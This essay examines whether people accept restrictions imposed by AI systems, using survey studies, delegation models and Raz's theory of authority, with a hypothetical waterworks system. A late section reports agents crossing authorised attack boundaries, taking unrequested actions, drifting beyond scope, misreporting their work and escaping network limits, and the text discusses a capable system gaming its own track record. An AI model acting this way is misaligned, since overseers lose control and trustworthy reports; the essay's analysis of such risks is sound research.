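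Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, tested the effect of explanations more directly. They told 929 participants in Germany, a sample close to the population in age, gender and education, that an AI would divide scarce goods among them and 40 others. The AI and the 40 others were fictitious. The goods were work tasks, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens and kindergarten places. Participants stated their preferences, waited while the others supposedly did the same, and then received either what they had asked for or something else.

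Before the result, one third of participants saw no explanation, one third read a short list of the factors the AI had considered, and the rest received a long technical account with a diagram of a neural network and a table of everyone's preferences. Esch and colleagues expected the short explanation to work best because it would inform people without overwhelming them.

The level of explanation made no overall difference to perceived fairness, trust, acceptance or willingness to use the AI. Bayes factors compare how probable the data are with and without a given effect. For these measures, the data were roughly 300 times more probable, or more, if the level of explanation had no overall effect. The explanations did not console the people who lost out, either. Even the best explanations described only how the AI allocated things in general. A participant who missed out on a garden never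 learned why someone else had got it, so the experiment cannot show whether a specific reason would have helped.

Appeals and explanations both count as fair procedure, but in these experiments only appeals clearly helped, and they made little difference when the decision was based on race or the day of the week. Appeals most likely helped because they can change the decision. Reading about a neural network tells people a little more about the system that refused them a garden, but it doesn't change the refusal.

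### Letting a machine govern

When the authority is a government, people may also care whether they had any part in the decision. Political scientists distinguish three kinds of legitimacy. *Input legitimacy* concerns whether citizens can participate and make their views count, *throughput legitimacy* whether the process is fair and transparent, and *output legitimacy* whether the results are effective and welcome. Surveys measure people's beliefs about these, so their findings concern acceptance rather than legitimacy itself.

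In April 2019, Starke and Lünich (*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*) asked 572 members of a volunteer panel to read about how the European Union divides its annual budget. One group read that EU politicians decide, as they do in reality. A second group read about a possible arrangement in which an AI decides alone, and a third read about one in which an AI makes suggestions and politicians pass them. All three groups saw the same pie chart of the resulting budget.

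In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) asked 1,205 Germans much the same questions in the summer of 2022. The sample matched the population in age, gender and education. This time the decision was where to put wind turbines. Either a citizens' council or an AI proposed the sites, and a regional authority made the final decision in both cases.

The next table shows the difference between each arrangement with AI and the one without it, in points on five-point scales. A dash means the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

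| Belief | AI alone decides (EU budget) | AI proposes, politicians decide (EU budget) | AI proposes, officials decide (wind turbines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens have a say (input) | −0.49 | −0.26 | −0.23 |
| The process is fair (throughput) | −0.35 | – | – |
| It will achieve its goals (output) | −0.22 | – | – |
| I approve of the decision (output) | −0.35 | – | – |

The last two columns show similar results, even though the studies differ in topic, sample and year. In both, having a human make the final decision removed every detectable disadvantage of AI except the feeling that citizens had less say. This finding is fairly secure for the wind turbines in the second study. The margin of error there for the fairness of the process runs from about −0.11 to +0.09 points, so any difference that was missed must be small.

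All these effects are modest. The largest, the loss of input legitimacy when the AI decides alone, accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Input legitimacy also had little room to fall, because even the existing arrangement with politicians scored only 1.9 out of 5. The remaining difference in the wind study may not be due to AI, because the human arrangement there included a citizens' council, which gives people more of a voice than ordinary planning does. Lünich and colleagues say the gap might be smaller compared with the usual administrative procedure.

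In the budget study, people approved less of the decision when the AI had made it alone, although the budget was identical, so they evidently judged the decision partly by who had made it. It is less clear whether they felt anything like reactance, because Starke and Lünich took their approval questions from a longer scale and left out only the two about reactance.

Lünich and colleagues also tested whether an emergency makes people more tolerant of AI. Half of their participants read a statement by Germany's economics minister, Robert Habeck, describing energy as a weapon in an economic conflict. Reading it had no detectable effect on how they rated either arrangement. The test was weak because Russia's invasion of Ukraine was in the news every day, and participants who had not read the statement already saw some threat to national security. Still, the result does not support the idea that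 people will accept decisions by AI if told that the danger is great. The waterworks' system would issue a similar warning whenever it blocked a change.

These results conflict with general opinion polls. In a German survey cited by Lünich and colleagues, only about 15 per cent of respondents favoured using AI in political decisions. Lünich and colleagues suggest that people are sceptical of the idea in the abstract but more pragmatic about a concrete problem. Another possible reason is that the poll question let people imagine an AI that decides alone, which participants in the budget study also disliked.

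### Liking the result

In several of these experiments, the strongest influence on people's reactions was whether the decision was welcome. In the allocation study by Esch and colleagues, people who got what they had asked for gave higher ratings on everything, including the fairness of the procedure. The Bayes factors were above 10 to the power of 150. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for an effect, not its size, but the outcome was also the strongest single predictor of people's reactions. Chance determined who got the garden, so a better procedure cannot explain the winners' higher fairness ratings.

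The wind study found a similar pattern. People who liked wind power were much more likely to approve of the decision and also more likely to call the process fair. Attitudes to wind power predicted perceived fairness about twice as strongly as trust in politicians or in AI did. This is a correlation, since attitudes to wind power can't be randomly assigned, but it agrees with the allocation study.

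Self-interest cannot be the whole explanation, because the Americans surveyed by Martin and Waldman were judging decisions about other people and still rated those with bad outcomes far lower. They may have taken a bad outcome as a sign that the program had made a mistake. That would also explain why bad outcomes lowered ratings more in trivial matters than in important ones. A playlist full of songs the listener dislikes is obviously a failure, but an applicant may be turned down for a job for good reasons.

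Tyler's findings seem to conflict with this, since the people he studied would accept a loss if the process was fair. Part of the conflict may come from what the experiments counted as process. Tyler's subjects were dealing with real authorities such as the police, and being heard meant that an official listened to them. A sentence saying that an independent firm audits the program every year is a weak substitute for that. The appeal was the closest Martin and Waldman came to testing a hearing, and it did help the people who had lost, as Tyler would predict.

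In an experiment on taxation, Engel and colleagues found that participants seemed to want a say mainly as a means to the result they preferred. If that is generally true, an appeal that never succeeds will soon stop making anyone feel better. But this explanation does not fit the drone experiment, where people given extra buttons felt better about their work, even though those buttons were all wrong answers and the people who had them crashed more drones. Possibly people enjoy having a choice while doing something, and afterwards judge an authority by what it gave them. The experiments measured different things, so both findings could be right.

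### Which decisions and which people

People's reactions also depend on the kind of decision. Participants in the study by Esch and colleagues rated the AI higher on every measure if they regarded the task as mechanical and lower if they thought it called for human qualities. They disagreed widely about which tasks were mechanical. Each of the four allocations averaged near the middle of the scale, with some people at each end. Because participants judged the tasks themselves, those who already liked AI may have been more willing to call a task mechanical.

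Martin and Waldman found that respondents thought automated decisions much less legitimate in important matters, such as jobs and insurance, than in advertising and music. The difference was 47 points in the simplest survey. Respondents appear to have held human decisions to much the same standards, which suggests that the difference does not reflect a special distrust of machines when the stakes are high. In a survey where humans made the decisions, importance lowered ratings by about 26 points, compared with 23 in the matching survey about algorithms. Bad outcomes and the use of race also lowered ratings by nearly the same amounts in both surveys, and the average rating was −17 for humans and −21 for algorithms.

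Other researchers disagree about high-stakes decisions. According to Lünich and colleagues, Araujo and colleagues found that people considered automated decisions about health and justice fairer than human ones when the impact was high, whereas Nagtegaal found that people preferred human decisions in complex cases because humans can adapt to unusual circumstances. A decision at the waterworks is both important and complex, and engineers might well see it as mechanical too, so it is unclear from these studies how people would judge it.

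General trust in machines makes a small difference. Milella and Cabitza surveyed 610 people in Italy for *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (2026); "algority" is their word for the tendency to treat algorithms as authorities on what is true. People who trusted automation more were slightly readier to see AI replace experts (a correlation of 0.26), to prefer its judgment in criminal cases (0.18) and to follow a navigation system over a friend's directions (0.16). The largest of these correlations accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in answers. People who attached more importance to authority in moral questions were, if anything, less willing to let an AI judge criminals (−0.11), so respect for human authority does not seem to transfer to machines.

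The Italian survey started with computer science students, who passed it on to others, and more than 60 per cent of respondents were under 26. It cannot show what most Italians think or whether trust causes deference, but the wind study supports its main finding. Participants who trusted AI more gave higher fairness ratings and were more likely to approve of the decision, and both associations were stronger when an AI had proposed the sites.

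### Restrictions by a system that knows far more

None of these experiments tests how people respond to restrictions set by a system far more capable than humans. Most are vignettes, in which people read about an ordinary program and give their opinion of it. People most readily accepted arrangements in which the AI only gave advice and a human decided. The surveys by Martin and Waldman and by Lünich and colleagues, and the EU study, predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so their participants had much less experience of AI than people have now.

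The drone experiment comes closest, since the AI there removed options and was always right. But the participants could see that it was right, because they knew what a crash was and learned within moments whether they had avoided one. Engineers at the waterworks who comply with a block get no such feedback.

Because outcomes matter so much to acceptance, an AI system that prevents rare disasters will seem to have done harm nearly every time it acts, even if it is right to block each time. If a system had blocked Washington's switch in 2000, it would have prevented a great deal of harm, but people would have seen only a city that still had too many by-products in its water and engineers who could not carry out a sensible plan. By the standards that participants in these experiments applied, that is a bad outcome, and they would probably have thought the procedure unfair as well.

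The effect of a very large gap in ability is harder to predict. People might defer more to a system with a long public record of being right, much as they do to a doctor. They might also resent it more, because a system that is better at everything leaves them with less to decide. The small correlations with trust in the Italian survey favour the first possibility, and the growing loss of meaning in the drone experiment favours the second, but neither study involved a system far more capable than people.

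Researchers could study this now with chess programs, which have long been far stronger than any human. A program could forbid moves that an amateur wants to play, for reasons the amateur could not follow even if the program displayed them all. The researchers could then measure how much the player would pay to make a forbidden move, whether that amount changes with the program's record or a right of appeal, and whether it matters that the player never learns what the move would have led to.

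## When it is reasonable to accept a restriction that one cannot check

People can misjudge which restrictions to accept. Whether an engineer has good reason to accept a restriction she cannot check depends on how much she could lose by accepting it, compared with deciding for herself. Economists compare such losses in models of *delegation*, which go back to Bengt Holmström's work in the early 1980s. In these models, a person can let a better-informed party decide, but its goals may not fully match hers, and she cannot pay it to behave differently. The models address only her own interests, and it may be wise for her to accept a restriction even from a system that has no right to impose it.

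### Deciding alone or handing over

*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) uses the standard version of the model, which is easy to apply to the waterworks. Somebody has to choose how tightly to restrict changes in the water treatment, on a scale from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (the tightest restriction that could ever be right, such as a ban on every change). The right level, θ, depends on the state of the pipes. The AI system knows θ exactly, but the engineer knows only that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

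She wants the level to be θ. The system aims for θ + *b*, where *b* is its *bias*. A system with a positive *b* is too cautious, perhaps because its developer fears lawsuits. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen level and that party's target, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

If the engineer decides alone, her best choice is the midpoint, 1/2, and her average loss is 1/12. If the system decides, it always chooses θ + *b* and she loses *b*². Handing over is therefore better when *b* is below about 0.289, where *b*² equals 1/12. She should accept even a system that errs by a quarter of the whole scale, always in the same direction, because her average loss would be larger if she decided alone.

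She should accept less bias if she knows more. Suppose she can narrow θ down to a range of width *w*. Her expected loss from deciding alone is then *w*²/12, and handing over the decision is better only if *b* is below 0.289*w*. For example, an engineer who knows the right level to within a fifth of the scale should accept a bias of at most 0.058. A wider epistemic asymmetry therefore makes it reasonable to accept more bias. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, call this the Uncertainty Principle, though they also construct a case with three unequally likely situations in which the principle fails.

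They also found that a better-informed decision-maker does not always serve the person better. When the decision-maker's bias is moderate, she can do better with an "amateur" that cannot tell certain situations apart than with an expert that can, even if she limits each one's choices in the best possible way. One likely reason is that a system cannot exploit a difference it cannot detect. When the bias is small, the expert is better.

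### Advice that leaves the choice to the person

The system could instead tell the engineer what it knows and let her choose. This would not restrict her, but a biased system has an incentive to exaggerate. If its bias *b* is 0.1 and she believes every figure it reports, the system can get its preferred level by reporting a figure 0.1 too high. If she learns to subtract 0.1, it has an incentive to exaggerate further.

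Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in equilibrium the adviser in this contest can reveal only which of several intervals θ lies in. At *b* = 0.1 the most informative report has two intervals, divided at 0.3. When the engineer hears "low", she picks the middle of the lower interval, 0.15, and when she hears "high" she picks 0.65. The system has no motive to lie, because at θ = 0.3 it wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, and on either side of 0.3 it prefers the true answer.

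Her average loss within an interval is the square of its length divided by 12. Weighting the two intervals by how often θ falls in them gives 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or about 0.031. If she hands over the decision, her loss is 0.1², or 0.010, about a third as much. In general, her loss is 1/48 + *b*² with the two-interval report and *b*² if she hands over the decision, so handing over is better at any bias. Reports with more intervals also give a loss greater than *b*². Once *b* reaches 0.25, no informative report is possible.

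Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows more generally that a person does better by handing over a decision than by taking advice on it, provided that the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes her worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This result is relevant to any power to lift a restriction.

If the engineer promised to follow every recommendation and kept her promise, advice would work as well as handing over the decision. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) explains that she would not keep it, because in a model of this kind any bias gives her a motive to override a recommendation once she has heard it. Advice can also fail altogether, since the adviser has no reason to gather information if she ignores its recommendations, and she is right to ignore them if it gathers none.

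A longer conversation can draw more information from an adviser than a single report can, and so can a neutral mediator who makes the adviser's messages less precise before passing them on. Goltsman and colleagues point out that a binding ruling can reproduce any result that either method achieves. This is the best argument for letting a system restrict people instead of just warning them, because when the system cannot explain itself and its aims differ slightly from theirs, a warning loses most of the information that a binding decision would use.

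### A ceiling on what the system may do

The engineer can also hand over the decision within limits. Goltsman and colleagues proved that, for any bias *b* up to 1/2, her best arrangement is to let the system choose any level up to 1 − *b*. They also considered arrangements that involve chance and found that none does better.

At *b* = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.9. When θ is below 0.8, the ceiling has no effect and she loses 0.01, as before. When θ is higher, the system stops at 0.9, which is the right level on average for those cases, and she loses about 0.0033 on average. Her overall average loss is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.0033, or about 0.0087. At the waterworks, such a ceiling might let the system delay a change of disinfectant or attach conditions to it, but not ban every change.

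The saving over 0.010 is small, but the ceiling makes more difference when the bias is larger. With the ceiling, the engineer gains from handing over at any bias below 1/2, instead of only below 0.289. As Anesi and Seidmann explain, the permitted range shrinks as the bias grows, until it contains only the level she would have chosen alone.

She can also limit the kinds of decision she hands over. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that delegating every kind of decision to a system requires near-perfect agreement in values. Delegating only particular kinds can be reasonable with moderate agreement, if the system's better information brings a large enough gain. An engineer might sensibly accept a system's blocks on matters of pipe chemistry but not allow it to set the price of water.

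### A small chance of a large bias

So far we have assumed that the engineer knows *b*. If she does not, her expected loss from handing over without a ceiling is the average of *b*² over the values she thinks possible. Because *b* is squared, large values raise this average disproportionately.

Suppose she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that *b* is 3. A level of θ + 3 is far beyond anything that could be right. The system might, for example, shut down the plant and leave the city without water. This possibility alone adds 0.01 × 3² = 0.09 to her expected loss. Even if the system is perfect the other 99 per cent of the time, she would do better to decide alone, with an expected loss of 0.083.

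A ceiling changes the result. A system with a bias of 3 would always choose the highest level allowed, so a ceiling of 0.9 reduces its average loss from 9 to 0.24. The table compares the arrangements, assuming the bias is either 0.1 or 3.

| Arrangement | Expected loss if *b* is certainly 0.1 | Expected loss with a 1% chance that *b* is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer decides alone | 0.083 | 0.083 |
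| The system advises | 0.031 | at most 0.083 |
| The system decides freely | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| The system decides, up to 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.011 |

The ceiling raises the chance of the large bias above which the engineer should decide alone from about 0.8 per cent to about 32 per cent. She uses this threshold to settle in advance how much power the system should have, whereas she used the earlier threshold for distrust to decide whether to heed a block that she was free to ignore.

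*Friend or Foe* (2025) considers an AI that wants either to help its users or to hurt them, and its users do not know which. The paper looks for ways to limit the damage by restricting the AI's discretion and structuring the information it gives.

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where the person has no idea how likely each value of θ is and tries to minimize her worst-case loss. If she must fix the rules in advance, no compromise helps, and she should hand over the whole decision when *b* is at most 1/2 and keep all of it when *b* is larger.

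She can do better by leaving part of the rule to chance. At *b* = 1/2, she could fix the level at 1/4 with probability 1/3, and otherwise let the system choose between 1/2 and 1. Fixing the level does badly when θ is high, and letting the system choose does badly when θ is low, so mixing them reduces the worst expected loss from 1/4 to 3/16. The best rule that He and colleagues found always allows a default level, never allows levels just above it, and sometimes allows a range of higher levels whose limits vary at random. At *b* = 1/2, the default is about 0.41, the forbidden gap runs from there to about 0.59, and the worst expected loss is about 0.17. The gap prevents an over-cautious system from tightening the restriction slightly, so it must either keep the default or impose something much tighter.

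At *b* = 0.1 this elaborate rule is negligibly better than free choice. It is useful in practice because it remains optimal when the person knows only an upper bound on the bias. But that bound must be below 1, so the engineer still needs some reason to think that *b* is not 3.

### What a track record can show

The system's past decisions could provide that reason. If the engineer always learned θ afterwards, she could subtract it from the level the system chose to get *b*. But later judgments about what would have been right contain errors too. If those errors are typically about 0.2 and are not systematically too high or too low, averaging over 100 decisions would give her *b* to within about 0.04.

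An average of this kind reveals little about rare failures. A system that is off by 3 in one decision in a hundred has the same average error as one that has a 1 per cent chance of being off by 3 every time. But the occasional error can stay hidden for a long time, while a constant error of that size would be obvious at once.

Statisticians use the *rule of three* for this situation. If a system has made *n* independent decisions without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because a system with failure rate *p* has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ of making *n* decisions without a failure, which drops to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. After 300 decisions without a failure, the engineer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, but not that it is below 0.1 per cent.

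A ceiling greatly reduces the evidence she needs. She needs about 370 clean decisions to be confident that the rate of large errors is below the 0.8 per cent at which free choice stops being worthwhile, but only eight to be confident that it is below 32 per cent.

These figures assume that the decisions are independent and resemble future ones. Several hundred decisions in one mild summer may all have depended on the same condition inside the pipes, in which case they provide much less evidence than several hundred independent decisions would. The system might also behave well only while somebody is testing it. *Friend or Foe* describes a 2024 proposal to address this by placing an AI in tests that it cannot distinguish from real work. A misaligned AI then either reveals its misalignment eventually or has to behave well all the time to avoid detection. The result requires many tests and an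 AI with imperfect memory, so it is less reassuring about a system that can recognise a test.

### Blocks that leave no record

When the waterworks' system allows a change that turns out to be harmful, everyone can see the failure. When it blocks a change and people comply, nobody learns whether the change would have done harm. A record of outcomes therefore includes the harms that the system missed but omits its false alarms, so a system that blocked everything would have a perfect record. False alarms are the errors that a bias towards caution produces, so the record would not reveal that bias.

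The engineers could get part of the missing evidence by releasing a random sample of blocked changes and counting how many cause harm. People have to draw the sample in a way the system cannot predict, because otherwise the released changes might differ from the rest. If the engineers released only the blocks they doubted, they would learn as much about their own judgment as about the system's.

In the earlier example, the warning sign meant a 17 per cent chance of harm. Suppose the engineers apply the method to changes where harm would mean a loss of 10 units instead of 50, against the same gain of 1. A block is then worth heeding only if the chance of harm exceeds 10 per cent. If 30 released changes all proved harmless, the rule of three would put the chance below about 10 per cent, and the engineers could conclude that such blocks are not worth having. If the sign really meant a 17 per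 cent chance of harm, 30 harmless releases in a row would occur only about once in 250 attempts, so the test would rarely lead the engineers to reject blocks that are worth heeding.

When harm would mean a loss of 50 units, the threshold is 2 per cent, and it takes 150 harmless releases to bring the estimate below that. If the system is right, each release loses 7.4 units on average, so the whole experiment would lose about 1,100 units, compared with about 20 for thirty releases at the lower stakes. Nobody could responsibly run the higher-stakes experiment on a city's drinking water.

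The engineers would therefore have to assume that the system is as reliable about serious harms as about minor ones. A random sample of minor cases cannot establish this, because the system may use different signs for serious harms, or its developer may have trained it to be much more cautious about them. A sample also misses harm that appears only after people have stopped checking for it.

When the possible harm is serious, the engineers could test the block by running chloramine through old lead pipes that supply nobody, instead of lifting it in the city. They could also give the system Washington's readings from 2000 and see whether it blocks the switch to chloramine. A block would prove little if the system had learned from later accounts of what happened there, so unpublished cases would make a better test.

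### Measures that the system can shape

All these checks require people to control the measuring. Rost objects that people would lose that control to a system far more capable than themselves, because it could anticipate the measures they would use to judge its record and shape the results. His objection is to the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory that an authority earns its standing by helping people act on reasons they already have. If the city judged the waterworks' system by lead readings, for example, the system might work out when the samplers were coming and flush the pipes first, so that accurate readings produced a misleading record.

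Rost adds that even an honest system changes the conditions under which people judge it. After ten years under its management, the pipes and the treatment would differ from what they would otherwise have been, and the engineers would have nothing to compare the results with. Somebody also has to decide whether the measures capture what matters. If the system understands how lead readings relate to health better than anyone else, only the system can make that judgment, so people would have to trust the system in order to check it.

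Central banks also alter the economies on which their results depend, but Rost agrees that people can hold them to account. Inflation figures are public, and legislators have their own economists who can assess whether a bank has met its target. His objection applies only where the asymmetry is radical and overseers have no such check.

The objection is very strong against a system that manages broad and slow outcomes, such as a city's health over decades. It is weaker when the outcome is narrow and outsiders can measure it themselves. If an independent laboratory tested the water at randomly chosen houses and dates and reported directly to the city, the waterworks' system would have much less opportunity to influence the results, however well it understood the chemistry.

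The problem can arise even with a cooperative system. Rost assumes that the system is at least trying to fulfil its mandate, and a mandate written in terms of lead readings gives it a motive to improve the readings. The engineers would then underestimate *b*. The gap in knowledge that makes a larger bias tolerable also makes the bias harder to measure, so a system's superior knowledge alone does not make it reasonable to give it more power.

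### Whether present systems stay within their authority

A ceiling protects people only if the system obeys it or cannot exceed it. Most of the evidence on this comes from *agents*, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. This evidence concerns agents that exceed what their users authorised, not systems that restrict people, but both cases depend on whether an AI system stays within limits that humans have set.

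*ScopeBench* (2026) tests agents on 30 security exercises that involve finding a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The user tells the agent which machines it may attack, but the flag is always outside that boundary, so an honest agent must fail. Depending on the model, agents crossed the boundary in an estimated 13 to 66 per cent of runs. In many of these runs the agent submitted no flag, and a judge found 331 such violations by reading the full record of each run. The tasks were designed to create pressure to cross the boundary, so rates should be lower in ordinary work.

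How clearly people state the limit also matters. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment with about 7,500 runs of ordinary, harmless tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, took unrequested actions in 0.0 per cent of runs when the instructions stated what it was authorised to do, and in 17.1 per cent when the experimenters removed that statement. The survey suggests that the agent responds to the statement and does not infer the limits from the task, but some limits may have been unclear without it. Either way, engineers should write the limits down instead of expecting the system to infer them.

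Agents can also exceed their authority through a series of steps that each seem reasonable. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes capable agents that try to do a good job and gradually use more data, tools or time than the task allows. A waterworks system could similarly extend a block on chloramine to related chemicals, then to maintenance that might disturb the pipes, until it controlled decisions that nobody had assigned to it. A small bias in each decision could therefore still take a system far beyond its mandate.

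In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA, says that the model continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also deceived more than its predecessor, at times misreporting what it had or had not done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision.

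In an interview in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between two goals for the company's models: staying within their authority and continuing to work when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent but worse at staying within its authority. In the model of delegation, training for persistence can thus unintentionally increase *b*, because the system comes to give more weight to finishing the task than its users do.

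Technical barriers have failed too. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September involving a different, internal model. During training that was supposed to run offline, an agent found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The article also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the already released GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

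These results do not measure *b* for a system that restricts people, but they make it hard to dismiss a 1 per cent chance of a very large bias, and they show that a system may exceed its ceiling. To illustrate with the *ScopeBench* rates, suppose that a system with a bias of 3 would exceed the 0.9 ceiling in 13 per cent of its decisions. With a 1 per cent chance of such a system, the engineer's expected loss rises from 0.011 to about 0.022. If the system would exceed the ceiling in 66 per cent of its decisions, her expected loss rises to about 0.069. Both losses are still below the 0.083 she loses by deciding alone, so an imperfect ceiling is much better than none, but the higher rate leaves her little margin for a larger or more likely bias.

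The misreporting also affects the track record. If a system's account of its actions is unreliable, the engineers cannot count clean decisions from its logs and need records that the system cannot edit. OpenAI's tests detected the problems before release, which is encouraging, but they also showed that a newer and more capable model can be worse than its predecessor at staying within its authority. An engineer who came to trust one version after 370 clean decisions would therefore have to restart much of the count when the developer installed the next one.

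## Whether knowing better gives a right to command

Suppose the engineers' checks come out well, and they have good reason to heed the system's blocks on pipe chemistry. Opening the ammonia feed in spite of a block would then be unwise. Whether it would also be wrong, because the system had a right to stop them, is a separate question. Someone who thinks that it would be wrong could argue as follows:

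1. On some question, the AI system decides better than the people it restricts.
2. Those people would act better, by the standard of their own reasons, if they obeyed the system than if they followed their own judgment.
3. Anyone whose directives help people in this way has authority over them on that question.
4. So the system has authority over them on that question.

The second premise can fail even when the first is true, because a system that knows more may also have a large bias. Philosophers mostly dispute the third premise, which infers a right to command from a fact about performance.

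According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a right to command can mean that a ruler is justified in enforcing its directives, that it has the power to impose duties by issuing them, or that it has a claim to rule that corresponds to those duties. When the system closes a valve, it needs only a justification for using force. Its rule against chloramine has moral force only if issuing the rule creates a duty. A claim to rule is the strangest to attribute to software, because engineers who broke the rule would presumably wrong the city's residents or the utility's board, not the program.

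### Raz's service conception

The best-known defence of the third premise is Joseph Raz's *service conception*, the theory that authorities gain legitimacy by helping people do what their own reasons support. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's, and admits that his answer may seem too thin because it relies on so few ideas. Placani (2021) sets out the parts of the service conception in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*.

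According to the *dependence thesis*, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The engineers already have reason to protect residents from lead and to keep by-products within the legal limit, so a block based on these reasons satisfies the thesis. A block meant to protect the developer from lawsuits does not satisfy it, even if the forecast behind the block is accurate. Raz also lets an authority consider some things that matter to its subjects only indirectly, such as the needs of a bureaucracy, so the system could review changes only once a month to keep the workload manageable.

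The *normal justification thesis* is the test of performance in the second and third premises. It holds that one party normally has authority over another if the second party would comply better with the reasons that apply to them by treating the first party's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. This is close to the comparison in the model of delegation, except that the engineer's reasons now include her duties to other people as well as her own interests. The result depends on who she is, so the same system might have authority over a trainee but not over a chemist who can estimate the right level herself.

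To have authority over the engineer, the system may also have to do more than outperform her. Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, says Raz's conditions are meant to ensure that authority is justified only when it is the best means for people to act on their reasons. In the delegation example with a bias of 0.1, a system that decided freely did better than the engineer alone, but a system with a ceiling did better still. On Kirby's reading, only the system with a ceiling would have authority.

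*Pre-emption* concerns how a directive affects the engineer's other reasons. Raz compares an authority to a judge who hears both sides and whose verdict then replaces their arguments. In the earlier example, the system had already counted the 1-unit benefit of chloramine when it blocked the switch, so the engineer would count it twice if she weighed it against the block. Raz therefore holds that a binding directive gives her a reason not to switch and a reason not to act on the considerations the system was meant to settle. She may still think about those considerations, and the theory does not forbid her to complain to the board.

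A directive excludes only the reasons within the authority's remit. If the system's remit is water chemistry and the utility has signed a contract to buy ammonia, the engineers may still count the contract as a reason to switch, but they must weigh it against the block.

Placani illustrates the theory with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who sees nothing wrong with the toys still has a reason to obey, because the club runs better when its board settles such matters. She would have the same kind of reason to obey if the board had decided the opposite. Because people can have a duty to follow a directive without seeing what is good about it, the theory is unusually well suited to AI systems that cannot explain themselves. Rost considers it the most promising route to legitimacy for a system that governs people.

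Raz limits the argument with the *independence condition*, under which an authority can bind people only on matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for themselves. Hardly anyone's life goes worse because a machine chose the disinfectant. But a city might reasonably want to decide for itself how much cancer risk its residents should accept in return for less lead, even if it decided badly. The system's block depends on that kind of judgment as well as on a forecast, so the system would have authority over the forecast at most, and it would have to use the city's weighting of the two risks.

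The condition also gives Raz part of an answer to the philosopher Robert Wolff, who held that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. Gur (2024) contrasts the two positions in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*. But the condition can be hard to apply. Placani objects that people may have no common scale for comparing the value of getting a decision right with the value of making it themselves. They may also be unable to tell whether a directive brings them closer to the right reasons, because what those reasons require is often vague.

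### Authority that nobody can recognise

Raz adds that people must be able to know that an authority meets his conditions. Without reliable grounds, he writes, their belief in it is haphazard. Kirby finds it hard to say whether the service conception presupposes this as a further condition, but Raz states it outright in a passage that Placani quotes.

Under this condition, a system at the waterworks could decide far better than the engineers and still have no authority over them, because nobody could establish that its decisions were better. On this view, a track record is part of what gives the system authority, as well as a reason to trust it. If Rost is right that a vastly more capable system could influence how its own record is measured, a system could lose authority by becoming more capable, because its subjects could no longer tell whether it was serving them.

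Placani also objects that if the engineer knows she would do better by treating the system's directives as binding, she has a reason to act as if the system had authority, but not a reason to believe that it does. People often act on assumptions they do not believe, as scientists do with a working hypothesis. Raz could reply that, on his theory, authority largely consists in meeting his conditions, so showing that the system meets them is most of what it takes to show that it has authority. This reply works only for someone who already accepts the third premise, and Raz accepts that the two conditions are not always sufficient.

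### Letting a machine's judgment replace one's own

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's idea of pre-emption from action to belief. She argues that an authority's belief gives me a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces my other reasons instead of adding to them. McMyler points out in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power* that in Zagzebski's first cases I trust the way someone else forms a belief more than I trust my own, and no testimony is involved. This fits the waterworks, where the system offers the engineer no argument and she infers its forecast from the block.

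In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks whether people should treat reliable AI systems in this way. The main argument for doing so is that partial deference reduces accuracy. Suppose the system answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions about the pipes correctly and the engineer 70 per cent, and that their errors are independent. In 1,000 questions they disagree 340 times, and the system is right in 270 of those. The engineer is right 900 times if she always adopts the system's answer, but only 800 times if she keeps her own in a random half of the disagreements.

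Lange nevertheless rejects pre-emption, for reasons that he thinks apply with more force to AI than to human experts:

- An authority may overlook something that a layperson knows. A strong record encourages users to assume that the AI has already considered it.
- People who grow up trusting a corrupt authority have trouble noticing that it is corrupt. Human experts at least hesitate or contradict themselves, whereas Lange thinks AI systems lack such signs of failure.
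- A doctor who drops her own reasons and adopts an unexplained diagnosis has no reasons left on which to build.

The second objection applies more to an image classifier than to a chatbot, because a chatbot can express doubt. But the doubts it expresses may be a poor guide to how reliable it is.

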